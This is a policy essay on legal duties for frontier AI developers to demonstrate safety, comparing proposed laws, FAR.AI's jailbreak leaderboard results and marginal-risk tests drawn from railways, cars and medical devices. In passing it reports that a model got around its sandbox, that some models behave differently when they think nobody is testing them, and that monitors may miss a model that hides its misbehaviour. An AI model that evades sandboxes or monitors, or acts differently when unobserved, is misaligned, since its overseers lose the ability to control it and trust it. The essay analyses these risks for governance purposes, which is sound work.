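Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down without a failure forcing it to. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. If he is not satisfied with the progress by January, the delay will continue. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026)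 reports that Anthropic is also holding back new frontier models from general release while it works on better classifiers to catch misuse, and that it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future ones.

This is the closest a leading company has come to imposing an affirmative duty on itself since Anthropic dropped its old commitment, but the company will judge its own progress and can end the delay when it likes. It also has an unusual reason for caution. METR, which examined internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Weeks before the delay, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. This appears to be the point at which its policy recommends that every developer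 make a strong safety argument.

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for capability thresholds within hours of Amodei's essay. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Critics of Amodei's first essay worried that tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards. This is a serious concern for any duty that few developers can meet, because a rule that only three companies can satisfy protects them from competitors.

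President Trump has opposed strict rules. InfoCom reports that he has argued for lighter regulation by citing the danger of China catching up, played down wider concerns about AI and warned that tight controls could slow American progress. His administration has relied on a voluntary accord with the companies. Amodei welcomed it, but argued that even one company going back on its commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

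Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has instead asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its guardrails. He pointed out that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for government limits. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry, not just one company. Mowshowitz did not know whether the lawsuit had merit, and some commenters expected it to fail on free-speech grounds. If the court granted the request, OpenAI would need outside approval to resume development, which none of its own halts in 2026 required.

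## Can the duty be limited to harms where a demonstration is possible?

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress limited three pollutants from cars and left crashes to other laws. It did not require carmakers to show that cars were harmless. A legislature could similarly name certain harms from frontier models and require developers to demonstrate safety only for those that someone knows how to test. Developers would then not have to prove the impossible, so the feasibility objection would mostly no longer apply.

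Several bills before Congress list the harms they cover, but a list can include harms that nobody can measure. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law covering four severe risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She agreed that a short list of grave harms is easier to administer in principle, but pointed out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. A legislature that kept only the testable harms would have to drop those two. Khan also thought the list was convenient for OpenAI because it left out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which are behind most existing AI regulation.

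### What a developer could show today

The confidence ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Harm | Argument | Evidence a developer could submit now | Reasonable confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons, weaker models | Inability | Capability tests after training the model as an attacker might | Fairly high for now |
| The same weapons, strongest models | Safeguards | Uplift trials and paid attacks on the safeguards | Moderate against amateurs, low against skilled groups |
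| Cyberattacks by users | Safeguards | Paid attacks, refusal tests and records of misuse caught after release | Moderate for ordinary crime, low for severe attacks |
| Loss of control | Safeguards, or inability for weaker models | Attacks on sandboxes, and replays of past misbehaviour | Low for the strongest models |
| Diffuse social harm | None for the model as a whole | Tests of particular uses, such as hiring | High for a few narrow uses, very low for the total effect |

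Biological misuse is the best candidate for a limited duty. The harm is specific, few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous help, and uplift trials can measure how much a model contributes. But *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, warns that there is no agreement on how to judge whether safeguards work, how to compare them across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers general guidance, but a regulator would still have to choose a method before requiring developers to use it. The evidence on chemical weapons is thinner, since the large randomised trial of 2025 covered only biology.

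Cyberattacks are harder to block without hurting legitimate users. A request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit it, so strict refusals also get in the way of defenders. But cyberattacks happen every day, so a developer can correct its estimates by comparing them with the misuse its monitors catch after release. Biological attacks are too rare for developers to do the same.

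For **loss of control**, a developer mainly has evidence about misbehaviour it has already seen. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, and that it had restored access some weeks later with new monitoring. To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be low severity. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that OpenAI decided to resume use without a formal standard for judging the evidence.

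The replays are good evidence that the new monitoring was better than the old. But they could not include misbehaviour that OpenAI had never noticed, which is what a regulator would worry about most. Oversight may also be getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits of all frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

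**Diffuse social harm** includes the spread of misinformation and the loss of jobs to automation. Wasil and colleagues suggested thresholds for both, but it is hard to see how a developer could show that its model was below them. Suppose a law allowed each model to eliminate 500,000 jobs a year, and five developers released models that each eliminated 400,000. Every developer would comply, but the models would together eliminate two million jobs a year. Economists would also struggle to work out which model had eliminated which job.

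Some social harms can be tested where a company uses the model. An employer can give a hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. A duty covering such harms should therefore fall on the employer or the company that sells the hiring system, as McDermid and colleagues recommend for other downstream risks. Not every legislator wants to separate these harms from catastrophic ones. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework addresses "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

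### A standard that a regulator could check

For misuse, at least one organisation has written a requirement that an outsider can check. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026. The standard, as described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), covers a set of publicly known types of jailbreak. A developer should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these types can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

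To define "reliably", the testers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. In the week of 13 July, they tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 chosen with expert guidance on each of four models. The costs in the table estimate what an attacker using the random method would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

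| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These tests also found no universal jailbreaks in the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so a law that required this much would not have stopped either company. It would have stopped the other two until they improved their safeguards, which Timm and colleagues say they could do with publicly described methods that other developers already use.

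A pass shows less than it may seem to. Timm and colleagues estimate that the standard's methods can combine in more than 100 million ways. By the rule of three, 1,000 random trials without a success suggest that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work, if the sample was fair. That still allows up to 300,000 working jailbreaks. The cost estimate is limited too. Miotti suggested in 2023 that a company might show that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000, but showing this by FAR.AI's method would take roughly seven times as many clean trials. Someone with a better method might also spend much less.

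The standard does not cover attackers who adapt to a particular model by trial and error, harms other than weapons and cyberattacks, or misbehaviour that starts with the model. FAR.AI acknowledges that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model". It intends the standard only as a minimum, and describes a full safety case as much harder to produce. A regulator could also use the standard as a minimum, refusing models that fail and asking developers of models that pass for the rest of the safety case. The developer of a weak model that fails the test but could not help anyone build a weapon should be able to rely on an inability argument instead.

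FAR.AI's results also show why a limited duty would have to bind every developer. If three models cost $14,000 to break and a fourth costs $58, a terrorist can choose the fourth.

### Who has to prove what under current rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an affirmative duty. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 5.1, signatories adopt safety measures "to ensure systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, decides whether the model meets them and goes ahead only if it does.

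OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices match the Code and California's SB 53. It includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers can't measure manipulation or loss of control well, yet signatories have kept releasing models. An affirmative duty evidently need not halt releases when developers judge their own compliance, but it may provide little assurance for the same reason. METR (2025) wrote a template for company policies, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, and said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

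California's SB 53 does not require a demonstration before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law is meant to help legislators, who risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 produces evidence that later laws can use, so it would suit a legislature that wanted to limit a future duty to testable harms but did not yet know which harms were testable.

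Anthropic's draft bill, which the company showed to members of Congress in October 2026, puts the burden on the government. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, applies only to foreseeable and imminent risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the clause resembles one in California's SB 53. The definition in SB 53 mainly determines what a company must plan for and disclose, whereas the one in Anthropic's draft limits when the government can act.

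According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident that AI laboratories have disclosed has come near those figures. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that something unprecedented was about to happen, using the kind of evidence that Anthropic found too ambiguous to support a strong argument either way. For loss of control, it is hard to imagine what would convince a judge except an attack already under way.

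In June 2026, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The bill might rule out some orders like this, because it lets no other agency halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic told Bloomberg that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

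The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in the summer of 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would not have to go to a judge first, but would still have to find danger.

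Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's rewrite of the bill would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. A developer could comply with such an audit just by opening its records, even though there is no accepted measure of self-improvement.

The American AI Security Act would mostly cover harms that testers know something about. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release so that it could look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another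 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Congress removed a similar default from the drug law in 1962. Khan criticises the same feature in OpenAI's June proposal, because a deadline makes the review only as strong as the agency's staffing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would give the largest role to the government. Federal agencies, including the national laboratories, would define hazard levels for AI covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, set the safeguards each level requires, and publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models, and check the safeguards during development. The approach copies the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

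The framework's text does not name its sponsors. In the same month, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a SAFE AI Act. The outline includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

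Biosafety levels work because people know what protects a laboratory worker from a virus. A laboratory may not handle the most dangerous viruses without the right equipment, but it can buy that equipment. Agencies could write similar levels for weapons and cyberattacks, perhaps starting from something like FAR.AI's standard. For loss of control, six months is very little time to decide which safeguards are sufficient. The agencies might set a level that no company could meet, which would amount to a halt, or list sensible precautions without knowing whether they were enough. The framework does not specify which they should do, or whether an examiner could stop a release.

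| Rule or proposal | Harms that matter | Who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control | The developer, by its own criteria | The developer's criteria settle it |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | The developer, with state checks on its claims | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control, above a damage threshold | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release goes ahead |
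| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The NSA, within a deadline | Depends on the NSA's recommendations, and release goes ahead if the review is late |
| November framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Federal agencies and examiners | Not specified |

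*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted a "duty of care" as well as a power to block models. A duty of care usually requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and a court can decide afterwards whether it did. A company can therefore comply without proving that its model is safe, but a ruling after a catastrophe comes too late to protect the victims.

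In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, a coalition that included FAR.AI said that the government, not the companies, must set the standards, and called for mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The argument for government standards is strong for harms with a known test, since FAR.AI has shown that an outsider can write a fair one. Where no test exists, the government would be no better able than the companies to say what counts as enough, though it would have less reason to be lenient.

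### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards only when a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. In its post of 30 November 2026, OpenAI described keeping people in control as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be the limiting factors on progress in the immediate term.

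According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's proposal starts with monitorability and builds on a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold.

Monitorability is a sensible place to start. Developers can already estimate it by making a model misbehave in known ways and counting how often a monitor notices. A monitor may also catch behaviour that nobody listed as a harm, which a test for weapons knowledge cannot do. And a developer could fail a monitorability test, as OpenAI's own figures for Astra suggest. But developers can only test a monitor on misbehaviour they know how to produce, so a good score is little evidence that it would catch a model that has learned to hide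 something else.

Deciding when a model has reached a threshold is also difficult. OpenAI wants to rely largely on perplexity, along with other tests. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the *i*-th token a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 4 would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Perplexity depends on which text the testers choose and how the model splits it into tokens, so two companies could report different figures for equally capable models. A shared standard would have to specify the text, keep it out of everyone's training data and adjust for differences in how models split it. All of this is possible, and much easier than measuring the chance of a catastrophe.

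Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and ask other developers to commit to the same. If they mean it, they accept that the duty could lead to a permanent halt above some threshold. They also concede that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". They don't say whose judgment that would be, and under the EU's Code it has been the developer's.

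### The harms nobody examined

The main objection to a limited duty is that the harms easiest to check may not be the gravest, so a regulator could approve a model without anyone having examined its worst risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to cause a biological catastrophe, and the duty requires its developer to cut that to 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control is 1 in 200, the total risk falls only from about 0.6% to 0.51%. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the total falls from about 0.11% to 0.02%. These figures are invented, but they show that the share of the total risk the duty removes depends heavily on the risk that nobody can measure.

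FAR.AI's results show the same problem on a small scale. With expert guidance, the testers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Under a rule that covered only biology and relied on the expert-guided test, Grok 4.5 would have counted as a complete success.

A bill can also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began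 during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

Supporters of a limited duty can fairly reply that the alternative is often no duty at all, which leaves biological risk unexamined too. But a limited duty could still do harm if it replaced stronger rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal tests exist, some harms may have no working rules for a period. Congress could avoid this by making the federal duty a minimum that states may exceed, as the September coalition, Trahan's rewrite and the SAFE AI outline propose.

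Another reply is that an approval should state exactly what it covers, such as "safeguards tested against amateur use for biological weapons". This would help buyers and journalists, and make it harder for a company to advertise its model as government-approved. But it would not protect anyone from the harms that the statement leaves out, because a model can't be released with only the covered risks.

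Testing for some harms also gives partial evidence about others. A model needs hacking skills to escape from a well-built sandbox, so if it fails even easy cyber tests, its developer has some reason to think it could not escape. Protecting the weights and monitoring agents also help against both misuse and loss of control. This reply is weaker than it was a few years ago because the strongest models now have those hacking skills, so developers can no longer cite a lack of skill as evidence that these models could not escape.

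The most convincing reply is to pair the duty with rules that do not require a demonstration of safety. For weapons and most cyberattacks, the developer would have to submit evidence and meet a standard. For loss of control, it would have to let examiners in, attack its own sandboxes, keep records of its agents' activity and wait a fixed time before using a new model widely. Any serious developer can do these things, and they would let officials look for warning signs instead of ignoring the risk. The remaining weakness is that, under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, officials who found something worrying but inconclusive could act only on imminent danger.

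Legislators could add loss of control to the duty once researchers have a good test for it, much as FAR.AI plans to extend its standard. But developers would then have a commercial reason not to invent tests for the gravest harms, because each new test would create a new obligation for them. A government could pay for the research itself. Khan also suggests that government assessors might be quicker and more independent than private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers.

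The legislature could instead set a date after which no developer may exceed a certain capability without an accepted test for loss of control. This would give developers a strong reason to look for one. If they found none by then, the law would halt the most capable models, which is the result that limiting the duty was meant to avoid.

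## Would a comparison with existing models be easier to pass?

A legislature could keep every harm in the duty but require developers to show less about each. A developer would have to show only that its model is no riskier than something people already use, rather than that its risk is below a set number. This is a test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Regulators of trains, cars and medical devices accept comparisons like this, with mixed results.

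The law would have to specify what to compare the model with. There are three main candidates:

- **An earlier-model test** asks whether the new model is riskier than one the same developer has already released.
- **A rival test** asks whether it is riskier than models that competitors already offer.
- **A replacement test** asks whether it is riskier than the person or tool it replaces, such as a human driver or a search engine.

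Whether a model passes depends a lot on which rival it is compared with. In FAR.AI's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was harder to jailbreak than xAI's Grok 4.5 but much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so it would pass a comparison with Grok and fail one with Claude.

### Why a difference can be easier to show

The invented developer in the discussion of moratoria estimated the risk that someone would misuse its model roughly like this:

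risk = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that the help leads to a catastrophe

Nobody knows the first or the last of these numbers, and testing the model will not reveal them. But if those two numbers are the same for the old model and the new one, they cancel:

risk of new model ÷ risk of old model = share that get past the new safeguards ÷ share that get past the old ones

If testers get past the old model's safeguards in 30 of 300 attempts and the new model's in 10 of 300, the new model poses about a third of the old one's risk, regardless of what one assumes about terrorists.

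Errors in the test can also cancel out in a comparison. In OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. If the monitor missed half of each model's misbehaviour, the ratio would be unaffected. If the two models misbehaved equally often and the flags were independent, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand times. The replays are much weaker evidence of how likely either model is to cause a catastrophe.

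Errors cancel in a comparison only if the models are alike in everything the test leaves out. A new model might be harder to break but more useful to the people who break it. If a third as many attackers get through but each is four times as likely to cause harm, the risk goes up by a third. The monitor's errors may not have cancelled in OpenAI's replays either, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

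Comparisons also do not help much with rare failures. Suppose a new model and an existing one fail equally often in a test. To be 95% confident that the new model's failure rate is less than 10% higher, the tester needs to see about 600 failures from each. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 60 million trials per model, 200 times as many as the rule of three requires to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The comparison is easier when testers can count something that happens fairly often, such as a successful jailbreak, and that rises and falls with the harm.

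### Trains and human drivers

French railway engineers have a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". It requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one of several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The rule suits railways because the existing system has an accident record and the new one does much the same job.

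The word "overall" allows engineers to trade one hazard for another. A driverless metro removes the driver's mistakes but also the person who might notice a passenger on the track, and it can pass if the total risk is no higher. Engineers can add the two risks together because both hazards cause deaths and injuries at rates they can estimate.

AI developers would struggle to add up risks across different harms. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 did much better than its predecessor on biology but no better in the other areas. To decide whether Grok 4.5 is safer overall, a regulator has to weigh fewer biological attacks against possibly more cyberattacks. The number of attackers and their chance of success differ between those harms, so these unknowns cancel when two models are compared on one harm but not when the harms are added together.

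For automated vehicles, Germany and Britain use a replacement test. A German government ethics commission proposed in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with them than without them.

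The British comparison is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or asleep. It is also harder to measure, because nobody publishes crash statistics for careful drivers alone. The second aim accounts for the amount of use, because a car that is safer per mile could still cause more deaths if people travelled much further in it. An AI law would need a similar condition, since a model that fails half as often per use but is used three times as much produces 50% more failures.

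Human drivers have a long record, although it would take hundreds of millions of miles to show that a self-driving car has a lower death rate. Some AI agents have a baseline nearly as good. If an agent takes over managing a company's servers from an administrator, the company may know how often administrators deleted the wrong thing. A chatbot's baseline is vaguer, because someone who asks it about viruses might otherwise have searched the web, read a textbook, asked a friend or given up. The randomised laboratory trial of 2025 was a replacement test, with the internet as the older tool.

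### Marginal risk in AI policy

The usual method for estimating the marginal risk of AI comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are general-purpose models that others can build on, and the paper is about those whose weights are widely available. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a conference at Columbia University, lists the method's six steps. For a novice who wants to make a known pathogen, they might go like this:

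1. Specify the threat, including who the novice is and which pathogen they want.
2. Estimate the risk without open models, meaning what the novice could do with the internet and a library.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as companies that check orders for dangerous DNA.
4. Present evidence of the risk that the open model adds, for example from an uplift trial.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, perhaps by checking more orders.
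6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to characterise the marginal risk. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. In 2024, then, comparing a model with existing ones was no more feasible than showing that it was safe outright, because hardly anyone had collected the evidence. Uplift trials have begun to provide that evidence for biology.

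Later writers have used the method for less dramatic questions, such as search. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) recommends that researchers compare search based on foundation models with ordinary web search. It also notes that the method gives steps but no exact criteria for judging the results. A regulator could follow all six steps and still have to decide how much added risk is too much.

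The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation if it demonstrates, partly by comparable performance on benchmarks, that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the Code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer of such a model need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model reports.

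*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can demonstrate that the large model is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. This comparison is sensible because a smaller model from the same family will seldom be able to do something dangerous that the largest one can't, and the largest has been through the full process.

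The reasoning is weaker for two models from different generations. Similar benchmark scores are poor evidence of how each model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and peralice's experiments suggest that even Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 differ in this behavior. Littlewood and Strigini's complaint that software has no accepted measure of similarity also applies here.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

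OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all three comparisons. The comparison with an earlier model covers versions distilled or fine-tuned from a model below the High threshold, which ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think their capabilities have increased significantly. The comparison with older tools is used in biology, where a model is rated High if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

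The comparison with rivals has caused the most argument. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are. OpenAI says in the framework that it would stay ahead of the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework's date.

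These conditions are stricter than a test that only compares a model with its rivals, which a company could pass by matching the worst model on the market. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. It also admitted in November 2026 that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, so it is hard to see how it could rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are worse. Outside tests such as FAR.AI's would help, but only for the harms they cover.

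OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews releases, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group looks at what other companies have released and at the public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not apply the rival clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release without OpenAI announcing anything.

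The clause apparently still stands. In August 2026 OpenAI said its rewrite of the framework would cover training as well as release. On 1 September it still applied the framework to Astra and linked to the 2025 update, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. The rewrite is already late by OpenAI's own plan, because the 2025 text says the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

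### When nobody tested the baseline

The FDA has the longest experience of what can go wrong with such comparisons. Under its 510(k) process, a company can sell many medical devices once it shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and if it works differently, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety. The company usually does not have to run a clinical trial, so the process is much faster than full approval.

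Congress created the system in 1976, and the first predicates were devices already on sale, most of which had never been systematically assessed for safety or effectiveness. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* that the process did not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, and could not do so while it was based on equivalence. It recommended a new system, though it did not claim that the devices on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA has kept the process.

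*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of comparisons behind DePuy's ASR XL, which the company recalled in 2010 after about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The chain includes some 95 devices over more than five decades, going back to early metal hips, some of which surgeons had given up because too many of them failed. At each step somebody had compared a device with an earlier one, but no comparison had to rest on a trial showing that either device was safe.

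A frontier model would also be a poor starting point. OpenAI released Astra without a numerical estimate of its risk, so a promise that the next model is no riskier than Astra doesn't put a known limit on the next model's risk. The EU's approach is better because the chain has to start from a model that went through the Code's full process. But the developer sets the criteria in that process, so the starting point is only as good as the developer's judgment.

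A supporter of comparison can reply that society has already accepted the baseline, whatever its risk is. That is reasonable for cars, since people know roughly how many die on the roads and still drive. The argument is much less convincing for Astra, whose users do not know how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe and did not vote on it.

### Ten small increases

No test can show that two models are exactly equally risky, so a rule against being "riskier" will in practice allow any increase too small to detect. That might be 10%, and if the tests rely on failures that are hard to find, it could easily be more. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after *n* releases can reach

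*r*ₙ = *r*₀ × 1.1ⁿ,

where *r*₀ is the risk of the first model. After ten releases this is 2.6 times the original risk, and after twenty it is 6.7 times. Every comparison along the way was fair, and every developer complied.

The law can prevent this in at least two ways. It can fix the baseline, so that each new model can be no more than 10% riskier than the first one. Or it can set a cumulative cap, so that the developer adds up the increases and must stop when they reach, say, 25%. The table shows the highest risk each rule allows, with the first model's risk as 1.

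| Release after the first model | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the first model | Previous release, with a cap of 25% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

Under the cap, a developer that uses its full allowance twice can make its next model only about 3% riskier. After that, it has to reduce the risk before it can add any. The cap is also fragile, because it relies on adding up estimates that each contain an error. If ten comparisons in a row each miss a 10% increase, the developer's total will show no increase when the real risk is 2.6 times as high. Comparing each model directly with the first avoids this, since a mistake in one comparison does not carry over into the next.

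A fixed baseline also makes gradual change easier to see. In another invented example, 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and each new model raises the success rate by a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 5% to 5.5%, a trial would need about 31,000 people in each group. After ten models the rate is 13%, and a trial comparing the tenth model with the 2021 tools would need about 200 people in each group for the same chance. A company that only compared each model with the previous one would run ten trials, detect no difference in any of them and conclude that AI had made no difference. OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline for biology is therefore a good one, and a regulator could copy it.

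Old models do become awkward to use as baselines. A trial's control group would have to avoid today's search engines, many of which show answers written by AI. An old model also becomes easier to break as attackers invent new methods, so testing it with this year's jailbreaks will make it look worse than it did at release, and the new model will look better by comparison. The regulator should therefore record how well the old model resisted attack when it was released. But then the two results come from different tests, and some of the errors that would cancel if both models were tested the same way no longer do.

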